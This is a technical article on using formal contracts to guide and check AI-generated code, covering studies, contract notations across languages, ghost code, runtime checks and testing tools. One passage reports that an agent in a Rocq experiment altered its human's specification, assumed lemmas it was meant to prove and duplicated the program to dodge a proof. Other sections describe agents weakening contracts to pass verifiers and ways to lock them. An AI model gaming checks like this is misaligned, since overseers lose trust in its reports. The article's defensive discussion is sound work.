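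Before the contract reaches the code-writing model, the fine-tuned copy checks it against the problem. It looks for clauses that are wrong, vague or missing, and for expressions that don't match their English descriptions. If it confirms a defect, it rewrites the contract and reviews the new version, up to five times. If no rewrite passes review, the original contract is kept. This step runs no code.

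| Problems solved, out of 1,007 | No contract | Contract from the original model | Contract from the fine-tuned copy | Fine-tuned, checked and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 |

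The full procedure raised the share of correct programs by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Just asking the original model to write a contract first raised it by at most one point, and Qwen3.5 27B solved one more problem out of 1,007. The full procedure improved results for all five models, which is some evidence that the effect is real, but the gain is small for a procedure that requires training a second model.

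Wrong contracts limit the gain. One problem required a calculation over every contiguous stretch of a sequence. The original DeepSeek model described this correctly in English, but its formal expression applied the calculation only once, and the code it then wrote failed. The model had also failed on this problem without a contract, so the wrong contract did not change the result.

Repair caused clearer harm. Across the five models, checking and repairing contracts turned 112 failures into successes and 73 successes into failures. Some repairs had added inaccurate constraints or removed useful ones. The difference between the two counts was not large enough to rule out chance for any single model. When Gidey and colleagues examined Qwen3.5 27B's contracts by hand, they found that the automatic check had flagged 211 sound contracts as defective and passed 185 defective ones. They judged that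 526 contracts needed no repair before the check, but classed only 426 as correct after the repairs. They may have applied a stricter standard the second time, but there is no evidence in these figures that repair improved the contracts overall.

Programs written from contracts that the reviewers judged correct passed their tests more often than programs written from contracts with a wrong clause (31% against 17% for Qwen3.5 27B). Problem difficulty probably explains part of this gap, since some problems are easier both to specify and to solve. By contrast, in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), generated programs with a postcondition passed tests less often than those without one, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points on three benchmarks. Those two groups may also have differed in difficulty, so the result does not show that writing postconditions made the code worse.

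### VibeContract

In *VibeContract*, Song Wang (2026), who also co-wrote the CG² study, proposes a broader workflow for vibe coding. A model first breaks the request into tasks and drafts a contract for each one, which the developer reviews. The model then writes the code from the approved contracts. Finally, the contracts guide the tests, and any test failures go back to the model.

In the paper's example, GPT-5.2 Instant answered the prompt "Build an ATM Java project for me" with a bank account class that accepted any starting balance, even a negative one. With contracts, the same model rewrote the class so that it rejected negative or infinite balances, empty account numbers and PINs outside the range 0 to 9999.

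This shows little more than that the workflow can produce a sensible result once. The paper prints a single constructor, the function that sets up a new account, and reports no tests, repeated runs or measurements of the developer's time. It also doesn't compare the workflow with a simpler prompt, such as a request to validate all inputs, which might have produced the same checks.

The contract printed in the example includes the precondition `this.balance >= 0`, an error of the kind that review should catch. In Java, `this.balance` is the new account's own field, which is still zero when the constructor starts, whereas `balance` is the amount the caller supplies. The precondition is therefore always true. Wang reports having checked all the contracts by hand and found them correct. The error did no harm here because the generated code tested the right variable anyway. Both contract and code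 also treat the PIN as a whole number, which makes 0042 the same as 42, and a test derived from the contract would not reveal the problem.

### Correctness by construction

A contract can also guide a model one statement at a time. In correctness-by-construction, a programmer starts from a Hoare triple for the whole program and splits it into triples for smaller pieces, following rules that preserve correctness. Suppose a loop searches for the position of the largest element in a list. At some point, i is the position of the largest element examined so far, and the next element, at position j, is larger. The postcondition for this piece is that i must be the position of the largest element with the new one included. The statement `i = j` achieves this.

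In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues asked four 2026 models to fill in 57 such pieces, ten times each. The models received the precondition and postcondition, the variables they could change and the surrounding code, but no description in English. The verifier KeY then tried to prove each answer correct. It accepted 79% of answers from Claude Opus 4.7, 72% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 69% from Grok 4.3 and 67% from GPT-5.5. The existing non-AI method solved 11% of the pieces.

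Since every model always had a contract, the experiment can't show whether the contract helped. It does show that strong models can work from formal conditions alone, at least when the program is only a few statements long. Even at that length, about 13% of the 2,280 answers were wrong, often because they referred to an object incorrectly, and another 11% were empty. In a further 4% the code was right but KeY could not prove it. Most pieces were either right every time or wrong every time, so asking the same model again would rarely have helped.

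### What to put in the prompt

The prompt should include both the contract and the plain-language description. All ten models in Xie and colleagues' study did worse with the contract alone than with both. If the contract uses a verifier's notation, the prompt should also state which types and operators belong only in the proof, or express the same clauses in the code's programming language.

There is little evidence on which kinds of clause help most. Gidey and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B one kind of clause at a time. It solved 211 problems with only postconditions, 208 with only preconditions and 204 with only invariants, compared with 213 with the full contract and 198 with no contract. The differences between the three kinds are too small to rank them.

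Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, took tasks that a model had failed ten times in a row, used test results to guide it to a working program, and had it rewrite the prompt so that the new version led to correct code. In 627 successful rewrites, the models added details of the algorithm in 57% of cases, input and output formats in 44%, examples in 24%, postconditions in 23% and preconditions in 7%. The models were older ones, and the percentages show what they added, not how much each addition helped. In one case, a request to convert numbers to binary had not mentioned negative numbers, and the rewritten prompt specified a minus sign in front. Postconditions like this are the kind most worth adding, because they settle cases that the description left open.

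For preconditions, Lim and colleagues' results favour giving the model a description and a few examples of forbidden inputs. But if every input must be checked, having a tool copy the approved clauses into the program is safer than asking the model to write them as assertions. The model may leave some out, and writing them may make it do worse on the main task. Copying also keeps the wording that people approved.

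Unlike the contract, assertions in the middle of a function depend on how the code works, so nobody can approve them in advance. The model can usefully write these itself. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) found that fine-tuned models wrote assertions that caught more planted faults than those a model wrote from a prompt alone. Such assertions can still repeat the model's misreading of the task, so they can supplement the approved contract but not replace it.

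No prompt guarantees that the code meets the contract. The model treats the contract as more text to consider, and nothing checks the finished program against it. In the CG² experiment, even when reviewers judged the contract correct, 64% to 75% of the programs failed their tests, depending on the model. Those were hard problems for fairly small models, but Kodetzki and colleagues found that much stronger models also gave wrong answers on pieces of code a few statements long. Detecting such failures requires running the contract's clauses as checks on the finished code, or proving that the code satisfies them.

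## Choosing where the specification and the proof are kept

A contract that exists only in a prompt is lost when the conversation ends. The project has to store it where a tool can read it before anyone can run it as a check or prove that the code meets it. Some languages let programmers write contracts in any function, and separate tools add this feature to others. Programmers can also write in a proof language and generate ordinary code from it. Or they can leave the code unchanged and keep the specification and proof in a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

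The samples below state, in each notation, that the list passed to `largest` has at least one element and that no element is greater than the result. They omit the contract's requirement that the result occur in the list.

### Languages with contracts built in

The simplified notation used so far is close to Eiffel's:

```
largest (a: ARRAY [INTEGER]): INTEGER
  require
    not a.is_empty
  do
    ...
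  ensure
    across a as x all x <= Result end
  end
```

Eiffel turns contract clauses into run-time checks during testing and drops them from the finished program (Schena, Mustafin and Kotovich, 2026, *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol*). Its verifier, AutoProof, works only with clauses that describe data through mathematical models, which a computer cannot execute. So an Eiffel contract written for testing may need rewriting before anyone can prove it.

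SPARK is a version of the language Ada, restricted so that the verifier GNATprove can analyse it. The contract follows the function's declaration:

```
function Largest (A : Int_Array) return Integer
  with Pre  => A'Length > 0,
       Post => (for all I in A'Range => A (I) <= Largest'Result);
```

Dafny's designers built the language and its verifier together. In its notation, `|a|` is the length of the list and `==>` means "implies":

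```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall c :: 0 <= c < |a| ==> a[c] <= r
```

C++ is the newest and by far the most widely used language in this group. C++26, the next version of its standard, adds preconditions, postconditions and a statement called `contract_assert` for conditions in the middle of a function:

```
int largest(const std::vector<int>& a)
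  pre  (!a.empty())
  post (r : std::ranges::max(a) <= r);
```

These clauses are ordinary C++ expressions, and C++ has no notation for "every element", so this postcondition calls a library function that finds the maximum. The standard does not include a verifier, and C++26 contracts are mainly a way to write run-time checks.

C++26 is not yet an approved standard, mainly because of objections to contracts. The first international ballot failed, with 13 national bodies in favour, 9 against and 12 abstaining, according to Techzine's *C++26 stumbles over controversial feature* (2026). Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, is among the critics who consider their design too complex and too little tested. The committee spent most of a six-day meeting in November 2026 on the objections. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that it voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to keep contracts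 and reissue the standard. He expects a second ballot.

The committee did make one change that matters for generated code. Whoever builds a C++ program can choose what happens to its contracts. The C++ site wrocpp lists the settings: a build can ignore contracts, report violations and continue, or stop the program. The same source file can therefore have working checks in one build and none in another. The committee added a label that fixes the choice in the source:

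```
pre<std::contracts::controls::enforced>(!a.empty())
```

If a clause with this label is violated, the program never continues past it, whatever the build settings. An agent that can edit those settings could switch off unlabelled clauses without changing a contract, so the label is worth using wherever a violation would do serious harm.

The GCC compiler has supported contracts since a release in spring 2026 (*gcc 16.1*, 2026). In May, Clang supported them only in an experimental copy, and Microsoft's compiler did not support them.

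### Ordinary languages with contracts added

The Java Modeling Language (JML) and the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language (ACSL) put contracts into comments. This is JML:

```
//@ requires a.length > 0;
//@ ensures (\forall int c; 0 <= c && c < a.length; a[c] <= \result);
static int largest(int[] a) { ... }
```

And this is ACSL:

```
/*@ requires n > 0 && \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
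    ensures \forall integer c; 0 <= c < n ==> a[c] <= \result; */
int largest(const int *a, int n);
```

The C version is longer because a C function receives only the address of the first element, so the contract must also state that the program may read all n elements. `assigns \nothing` replaces `a = old a` from the original contract.

Java and C compilers skip comments, so colleagues who don't have the verifier can still build the project. But an ordinary build also succeeds when a contract is false, or even when it contains a typing error, and only running the verifier reveals either problem.

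Verus extends the syntax of Rust instead:

```
fn largest(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (r: i32)
  requires a.len() > 0,
  ensures forall|c: int| 0 <= c < a.len() ==> a[c] <= r,
```

Rust may eventually have built-in contracts. The Rust Project's *Module contracts* describes `requires` and `ensures` attributes, which work only in the experimental "nightly" version of the compiler. In October 2025, the compiler warned anyone who enabled them that the feature was "incomplete and may not be safe to use". Compiler code from February 2026 allowed contracts only on functions with bodies. Most function declarations in a Rust trait, which lists functions that several types must each implement, have no body, so programmers could not yet write one contract for all the implementations. The Rust Project's goals for 2026 include contract clauses about ownership, the system by which Rust tracks which part of a program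 controls a piece of memory.

Much of the demand came from an effort to verify Rust's standard library. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that contributors wrote 725 proof harnesses by hand, 694 of them with function contracts. A harness is a small program that calls a function with arbitrary inputs so that a tool, in this case Kani, can check every case. This work persuaded the Rust language team to accept contracts as an experiment. But the number of handwritten contracts levelled off around October 2025, when they covered a small fraction of about 34,000 functions.

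The project then generated 16,748 harnesses automatically, and Kani verified 11,970 of them. These harnesses need no contract because they check for errors that are wrong in any function, such as reading outside an array, but they cannot establish that a function returns the right answer. Zech (2026) reports in *Kani* that contracts in industrial projects let the tool check that results were correct, not only that the code didn't crash, and exposed six previously unknown bugs.

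### Proof languages and separate proof assistants

In a proof language such as F*, the contract can be part of a function's type:

```
val largest (a: list int { Cons? a })
  : Tot (r: int { forall x. List.Tot.mem x a ==> x <= r })
```

`Cons? a` means that the list is not empty. Programmers write the code and proof in F*, and a tool then produces C from them. Rocq, an older proof assistant, can similarly produce OCaml code, and Dafny's compiler can translate programs into several common languages. Nobody should edit the generated code by hand, because the proof concerns the source and would not cover the edit.

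If the program must stay in an ordinary language, the proof can live elsewhere. In Lean, the statement about `largest` would look roughly like this:

```
theorem largest_bound (a : List Int) (h : a ≠ []) :
  ∀ x ∈ a, x ≤ largest a
```

Here `largest` has to be a Lean version of the real function, and the proof applies to the real function only as far as the two match. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) wrote the same data structure in Verus and in Lean. It stores a set of numbers below a limit d as single bits, packed into 64-bit words, so it needs d/64 words, rounded up. In Lean, Crichton could write this as (d + 63)/64, because Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit. In Rust, d + 63 can exceed the largest 64-bit number. If d is itself that number and the addition wraps around, the sum is 62 and the formula gives zero words. Verus rejects code that could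 overflow, so Crichton wrote a longer formula there. If someone proved the short formula in Lean and copied it into Rust by hand, the program would be faulty even though the proof was valid.

A translator reduces this risk. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes using two translators to turn cryptographic Rust libraries into Lean, then proving that the translated code matches mathematical specifications in existing Lean libraries. This suits cryptography, where the specification is mathematics that would be awkward to write in Rust. Programmers can leave the production code as it is, but the proof depends on a correct translation.

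| Arrangement | Examples | Where the contract is | What connects the proof to the program that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the language | Eiffel, SPARK, Dafny, C++26 | On the function | The verifier and compiler use the same source (C++26 has no standard verifier) |
| Added to an ordinary language | Verus, JML, ACSL | On the function, in comments or extra syntax | The verifier and compiler use the same source |
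| Proof language | F*, Rocq | In the proof language | A tool generates the program from the proved source |
| Separate proof assistant | Lean, for Rust code | In other files or another project | A tool or a person writes a model of the program |

For most existing projects, the programming language determines the choice. A team with a large Java program is unlikely to rewrite it in Dafny, so it will use JML or nothing. Teams have more choice when they write new components, and agents make an unfamiliar language less of an obstacle. In mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, a programmer who could read SPARK estimated that a small verified function would take several hours to write, but Claude Code produced one in about an hour.

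### Ghost code

The function was a fast way of raising a number to a power. With shorter parameter names, the main part of its specification was:

```
function Power (B : Word; E : Natural) return Word is
  (if E = 0 then 1 else B * Power (B, E - 1))
  with Ghost;

function Fast_Power (B : Word; E : Natural) return Word
  with Post => Fast_Power'Result = Power (B, E);
```

`Power` is the textbook definition and multiplies once for each unit of the exponent, so an exponent of a million would take a million multiplications. `Fast_Power` repeatedly squares the base and needs only 26 for the same exponent. The postcondition requires the two to give the same result, but `Power` never runs because `Ghost` marks it as code for the proof only. Claude's implementation also contained a ghost procedure that proves B^E = (B × B)^(E/2) for even E, which the squaring method relies on.

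Contracts and loop invariants used only for proof are ghost code too. Verus removes all ghost code before compilation, so a proof, unlike a run-time check, adds nothing to the program's size or running time. The build takes longer instead, because the verifier runs then.

Removing ghost code is safe only if the program behaves the same without it. Verifiers therefore let ghost code read the program's variables but not change them. Ghost code can also use types that no machine has, such as Verus's unbounded integers, `int`.

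But a shortcut in the proof disappears along with the rest of the ghost code. In Verus, `assume` makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, and after `assume(false)` it will accept even `2 + 2 == 5`. The finished program contains no trace of the `assume`, so someone has to look for it in the source.

### What co-location buys

Co-location means keeping the specification and proof in the same file or project as the code. If the build runs the verifier, a change that breaks a contract then fails like any other build error. The Verus guide gives the example of a function that multiplies an 8-bit number by 8:

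```
fn octuple(x1: i8) -> (x8: i8)
  requires -16 <= x1 < 16,
  ensures x8 == 8 * x1,
```

A signed 8-bit integer cannot exceed 127, so `octuple(20)` would overflow. If an agent adds that call anywhere in the verified part of the project, Verus rejects the program and reports the call and the clause it violates.

An agent that opens the file also gets the contract without anyone having to paste it into a prompt. An agent writing a caller can often work from the contract without reading the function's body, because Verus checks each function using only the contracts of the functions it calls. For example, if `octuple` has no `ensures` clause, Verus cannot prove that `octuple(10)` equals 80, even though the code returns 80. C++26 contracts have a similar advantage because programmers write them on declarations, where language models and other tools can read them, as Citadel Securities notes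 in its summary of a talk by Timur Doumler. There is presumably still a risk that a model copies proof-only types into executable code, which Xie and colleagues found with contracts in prompts.

Proof hints beside the code can also help an agent. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes returning to SPARK code he had proved seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but a newer version of the prover no longer accepted the proof, and he expected the repair to take him several days. An agent, given a few high-level hints, did it in about an hour. Ochem credits the structure of the code, in which specifications defined what was correct and assertions recorded why. He is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. He did not try the repair without the assertions, and the agent also had his original blog post about the proof.

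Keeping the contract beside the code lets reviewers see the new code and any new contract in the same proposed change. If the specification is in another project, a reviewer may approve the code without anyone noticing that the specification is out of date.

### Crowded files and weakened contracts

Proofs take up space. `Fast_Power` needs only a few lines of ordinary code, but Claude's first attempt at the body ran to more than 130 lines, and most of the extra lines were there to help the prover. When Claude started again and added only what the prover needed, the body came to 50 lines. The problem is worse in larger programs. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an experiment for the software consultancy Tweag that produced a proof file of more than 7,000 lines, which Spiwack no longer understood.

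Crowding also makes it easier to miss a change to the contract, and an agent told to make the verifier pass may have a reason to change it. Take the faulty version of `largest` that stops before the last element. The right repair is to the loop. But the proof will also succeed if the agent changes one clause of the postcondition:

```
for every c from 1 to count(a)-1:  a[c] <= result
```

The contract now permits the fault, so the function may return 0 when given 0, 1. Verified callers give some protection, because any caller whose proof depends on the original clause will stop verifying. If no caller's proof depends on it, the build passes.

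Spiwack saw behaviour of this kind when he used an agent to write a small SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. He set out to write only the specifications and a few types, and to let the agent write all the code and proofs. He worked in Rocq, generated OCaml from the result, and kept specifications and implementation in separate files as far as he could. The agent altered his specification, assumed lemmas (intermediate results) that it was supposed to prove, and bypassed the boundaries between parts of the program. It once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was correct.

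The same agent was good at much of the work. It repaired proofs after changes to the code, and when it decided something was unprovable, it produced counterexamples that helped Spiwack find his own mistakes. He was most impressed that it noticed missing lemmas and added them in another file, a chore that had always slowed him down. He thought the project went considerably faster than writing both the program and its proof by hand, but slower than writing the program alone. This was one person's experience with one small program, and he did not count how often the agent cheated. But it does show that separate files are not enough if the agent can write to all of them.

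### Keeping the contract out of the agent's reach

SPARK's separation of interface and body files is a convenient boundary for file permissions. Interface files (`.ads`) contain public declarations and contracts, while body files (`.adb`) contain the code, loop invariants and most of the proof. A project can let the agent read both but write only to the bodies. In the `Fast_Power` example, the interface was about a quarter of the code, and mmapped.blog's author would review only that part, with a quick glance at the rest to make sure the agent had not cheated. The glance is necessary because a SPARK body can contain `pragma Assume`, which works like `assume` in Verus. According to a comment in the interface, the number of multiplications is proportional to the logarithm of the exponent, but the contract covers only the result, so a body that multiplied a million times would pass.

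Eiffel keeps the contract and the body in one file, but a tool can still treat them separately. Schena and colleagues built a language server, a program that gives code editors information about a project, and connected it to a language model and AutoProof. In the command they tested, the model proposes a new version of a faulty function, the tool leaves the contract unchanged, and AutoProof tries to verify the result. If the proof fails, the model tries again, up to ten attempts in all. They ran the command on 539 faulty functions with correct contracts, from datasets that other researchers had published by 2021, so the faults did not come from today's models.

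| Faults repaired | Full prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 90% |
| Laguna XS | 85% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82% | 77% |

The full prompt added a guide to Eiffel's syntax, a template, a list of available variables and the verifier's error message. Both prompts included the function and its contract, so the difference in results does not measure the value of having the contract in context. The results do show that models can repair small functions when the contract is locked. Many of these functions were textbook exercises, such as absolute value and binary search, and the models may have seen the solutions in training.

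Another command in the same tool lets the model rewrite a whole class, including its contracts, and keeps any version that AutoProof accepts. A weakened contract would pass that test, so a team using this command would need to protect the contracts some other way. Schena and colleagues did not evaluate the command.

Protection must cover every definition the contract uses. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* gives an agent the fixed statement that reversing a list twice returns the original list (`rev (rev l) == l`). If the agent redefined `rev` to return its input unchanged, the statement would be trivially true. The guide therefore recommends checking whether the agent altered any definitions or signatures, and proving a concrete case such as `rev [1;2;3] == [3;2;1]`. F* also has an option that turns every unproved assumption into an error. Agents working with interfaces written by human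 experts completed a change of 253 commits across hundreds of files.

It is enough to lock the contracts that people approved and the definitions those contracts depend on. Locking every specification would go too far, because an agent needs to write contracts for its own helper functions and add lemmas, which was the ability Spiwack valued most. The build server can enforce the lock by replacing the agent's versions of the locked files with its own copies before it runs the verifier. An agent that cannot write to the server's copies then gains nothing by editing the locked files.

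Sometimes the contract is wrong. Spiwack, for example, left parts out of his solver's main invariant, which was about 50 lines long. The agent should be able to propose a correction, but as a separate change with its own review, ideally by the people who approved the original. Spiwack recommends placing the important statements where they stand out, because reviewers overlook them in a long list of updated proofs.

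A verifier can help to sort these proposals. Suppose the old contract has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the new one has P′ and Q′. Existing callers lose nothing if

$$P \Rightarrow P' \quad\text{and}\quad (P \wedge Q') \Rightarrow Q$$

The new contract must accept every call that the old one accepted, and for those calls it must guarantee at least as much. Eiffel has long used essentially this rule for inherited functions. The weakened clause of `largest` fails the second condition, because returning 0 for the input 0, 1 satisfies the new postcondition but not the old one. A change that fails either condition needs a human decision. A change that meets both can still be unsound, for example if it adds a clause that correct code cannot satisfy.

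### Proof-carrying code

The person who runs a program may have no reason to trust whoever built it. George Necula's proof-carrying code, from 1997, addressed this problem for programs that move between computers. The recipient decides which safety rules a program must obey. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys them, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is usually easy, so the supplier has the harder task. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the check fails, or the altered program still obeys the rules. Early uses covered basic properties such as memory safety and restrictions on access to data.

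In this arrangement, the proof comes with the code, but the recipient keeps the specification. This also solves the weakened-contract problem. A build server can apply the same principle to an agent by keeping its own copy of the contract.

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, adapted the idea to code written by language models. In their design, the user picks a safety rule, such as a ban on file paths containing "..", from a list instead of writing a formula. The system attaches the rule as preconditions to every function that can access the file system, such as the one that joins a folder name to a file name. The model then writes Dafny code, and the user's own computer runs the verifier. In the prototype, the researchers still had to translate the rules into preconditions by hand.

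They tried it on one task, with GPT-4. The function had to take a file name and return its full path inside the folder `/home/user/documents/`. GPT-4's ordinary Python version accepted the name `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder to a file the user should not reach. With the new system, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed verification on the first attempt. Shortened, it was:

```
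method CreateFullPath(filename: seq<char>) returns (fullPath: seq<char>)
  requires !has_dangerous_pattern(filename)
{
  var directory := "/home/user/documents/";
  fullPath := Join(directory, filename);
}
```

The body of GPT-4's function does not check the file name. GPT-4 satisfied the precondition of `Join` by giving its own function the same precondition, which makes the caller responsible for meeting it. Meyer's division of responsibility allows this, and a verified caller would have to prove that the name is safe. But if unverified code passes in a name from a web form, a dangerous path can get through unless someone adds a run-time check where the input arrives. Kamran and colleagues ruled out contradictory preconditions, which would have made the proof meaningless, but they verified the function without a caller.

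Their system is also less simple than Necula's, in which the recipient needed only a small program to check a finished proof. A Dafny user receives annotated code and has to run the full verifier, which searches for the proof again.

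## Running contracts as checks and as a source of tests

A contract can expose faults even without a verifier. If its clauses are executable, the program can evaluate them at every call, and a testing tool can use them to check results on inputs for which nobody has worked out the expected output. Both methods work in ordinary programming languages and take far less effort than a proof.

### What happens at a call

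Python has no built-in contracts, so a programmer can check `largest` by wrapping it in a second function for callers to use:

```
def largest_checked(a):
    if len(a) == 0:
        raise ValueError("precondition violated")
    old_a = list(a)                       # save the list as it is now
    result = largest(a)                   # run the function itself
    assert all(x <= result for x in a)
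    assert result in a
    assert a == old_a
    return result
```

The wrapper tests the precondition first, because the body might do damage on an input it cannot handle. It then saves the values the postcondition refers to as `old`, runs the body and tests the postcondition. Languages with built-in contracts add equivalent steps automatically. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) encodes Python contracts in much the same way, with one error type for preconditions and another for postconditions, so that a tool can determine whether the caller or the function is at fault.

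Saving old values is easy to get wrong. If the fourth line of the wrapper were `old_a = a`, Python would create a second name for the same list instead of a copy, and the last check could never fail. Even `list(a)` copies only the outer list, which is not enough if the elements are lists that the function might change. Running the wrapper on a version of `largest` that overwrites its input would expose either mistake.

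An object often has to break its class invariant briefly while it is changing, so Eiffel checks invariants when a call from outside the object begins and ends, but not when the object calls its own functions. This still produces some false alarms. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a binary tree. To remove its left child, a node first clears its link to the child, then calls the child to clear the link back. When that second call begins, the child still links to a parent that no longer links to it, so the child's invariant is false, even though the call is about to repair it. Polikarpova and colleagues added an annotation that suspends such a check until the parent has finished its work.

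### Violations and costs in production

During testing, a program should normally stop at the first violation, because later failures may only be consequences of it. In production, the right response depends on what the program does. A web server can abandon one request and continue serving others, while a payment system should stop before money moves. If a clause might be wrong, as is the case for many that a model has drafted and nobody has tested, it makes sense to log the violation and continue, so that a wrong clause doesn't shut down a working program.

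The argument for leaving checks on is that users will supply inputs that no test included. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, point out that a postcondition checked at run time can stop the program before it produces corrupted values. The argument against is that checks take time, and the amount varies enormously between clauses. Checking the precondition of `largest` takes the same tiny amount of time for any list. The rest of the wrapper copies the list once and reads through it up to three more times, so a fully checked call makes about five passes, compared with one for the function alone. The difference is larger for binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list of a million elements with about 20 comparisons, while checking its precondition, that the list is sorted, takes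 999,999.

A reasonable policy is to keep fast checks on everywhere and slow ones only where an error would do serious harm. The other slow checks can run during testing or on a small sample of production calls. If a verifier has proved that a function meets its postcondition, checking the postcondition at run time adds little, but the program still needs to check the precondition wherever unproved code calls the function.

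If a team plans to switch checks off, evaluating a clause must not change anything the program uses, as with ghost code. Python ignores `assert` statements in optimised mode, so a check that must always run needs an ordinary `if`, like the precondition in the wrapper.

Polikarpova and colleagues found that elaborate contracts did not significantly slow automatic testing overall. In the same testing time, their tool ran 44.4 million tests with the elaborate contracts and 42.5 million with simpler ones. But random tests mostly use small data structures, and the researchers suspect that the overhead grows with larger ones, so the result is weak evidence about overhead in production.

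### Judging outputs without knowing the right answer

A test needs an input and an oracle, which is a way of deciding whether the output is right. Most handwritten tests store one expected output for each input. A contract can check the output for any permitted input, so a computer can generate as many inputs as time allows.

For generated code, the oracle is often the weakest part of the test. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had five language models write programs for four standard benchmarks, then ran model-written tests on the faulty ones. They counted a fault as triggered if the faulty program's output differed from the correct one, and as detected only if the test also rejected that output. On about 6,000 difficult faults, the tests triggered between 32% and 39% but detected only 1% to 2%. Detection was low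 mainly because the expected outputs were wrong, a known risk when a model writes tests for code that is already faulty. When the researchers hid the code and asked for expected outputs based on the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6%.

These rates describe the hardest cases. Hamidi and colleagues discarded 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs because almost any test would expose them, then kept only the hardest fault for each task. The models were mostly small and cheap. Still, in these cases better inputs would have achieved little without a better oracle. The study did not test contracts, but if people approved a contract before the code existed, the expected results would not be copied from faulty code.

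### Random and property-based testing

AutoTest, a tool for Eiffel, uses contracts to test programs without the programmer writing any tests. It creates objects and calls their functions with random arguments. If AutoTest's own call violates a precondition, the tool discards the input as invalid. If a postcondition fails, AutoTest has found a fault in the function. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) explains that AutoTest also counts it as a fault when one function in the program violates the precondition of another function it calls.

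Testing a contract with random inputs works badly when few of them satisfy the precondition. If a function requires a sorted list, for example, only about one in 3.6 million random lists of ten different numbers is valid. Property-based testing lets the programmer describe how to generate valid inputs, such as by producing a random list and sorting it. The programmer also states properties that every output must have, which can be the clauses of the postcondition.

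Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, give an example in Hypothesis, the main property-based testing tool for Python. A sorting function picks the first element, puts smaller elements before it and larger ones after it, and repeats the process on both groups. It mistakenly drops any other element equal to the first. In slightly simplified form, the test is:

```
@given(lists(integers()))
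def test(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert is_sorted(ys) and same_elements(xs, ys)
```

`@given` makes Hypothesis call the test with many different lists of integers. Given `[2, 1, 2]`, the function returns `[1, 2]`, which is in order but has lost an element, so only the second property fails. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler input that still fails. Here the simplest is `[0, 0]`, which makes it obvious that duplicates are the problem.

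### Symbolic execution with CrossHair

Some faults appear on so few inputs that random generation will almost never reach them. Symbolic execution calculates an input that would cause a violation instead. CrossHair does this for Python, and Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, explain how. CrossHair calls the function with symbols in place of actual values. As the function runs, CrossHair records each calculation as a formula and each branch as a condition on the symbols. At the end of a path through the code, it asks an SMT solver for an input x such that

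$$\text{Pre}(x) \;\wedge\; \text{Path}(x) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{Post}(x, f(x))$$

The input must satisfy the precondition, make the program follow that path and violate the postcondition.

In the faulty version of `largest` whose loop stops one step too early, the loop never runs on a two-element list p, q, so the function returns p. The postcondition requires both elements to be at most p, so the solver looks for values with q > p. It might return 0, 1, the same failing input as before, without trying any others. The method can also find a fault that appears on one particular list, as long as the code compares its input with that list, because the comparison becomes one of the conditions the solver has to satisfy.

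CrossHair also checks the preconditions of functions that the code calls. Suppose a function takes z and passes z − 10 to another function, which requires its argument to be at least zero. CrossHair will find an input such as z = 0 and report the failure as an error in the caller.

If CrossHair finds no violation, that usually doesn't prove the code meets its contract. Loops and branches can create more paths than CrossHair can explore in the time available. Its solver also handles some operations poorly, such as matching text patterns, parsing dates and hashing, so CrossHair falls back on specific values for them.

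### How much a stronger contract catches

The best evidence from before language models comes from a study of human-written code by Polikarpova and colleagues. They took 21 classes from EiffelBase, a library of lists, trees and other data structures that Eiffel programmers had used for more than 20 years. The library already had ordinary contracts. The researchers replaced the postconditions and invariants with nearly complete ones, changed very few preconditions and left the code alone. They then ran AutoTest on both versions for the same length of time, 1,680 hours in all.

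AutoTest found 48 genuine faults with ordinary contracts and 103 with the stronger ones, including 62 that the ordinary contracts could not have exposed. The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 different faults found with the two versions.

One of the faults was in `merge_right`, which inserts one list into another just after a cursor. The original postcondition was:

```
count = old count + old other.count
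index = old index
```

The weaker postcondition requires only that the merged list has the right length and that the cursor does not move. When the cursor is before the first element, merging "un" into "fold" should give "unfold", but the function returned "funold", which has the right length. The stronger postcondition defines the whole result as the part of the old list up to the cursor, then the inserted list, then the rest of the old list. With this postcondition, AutoTest found the fault without further help.

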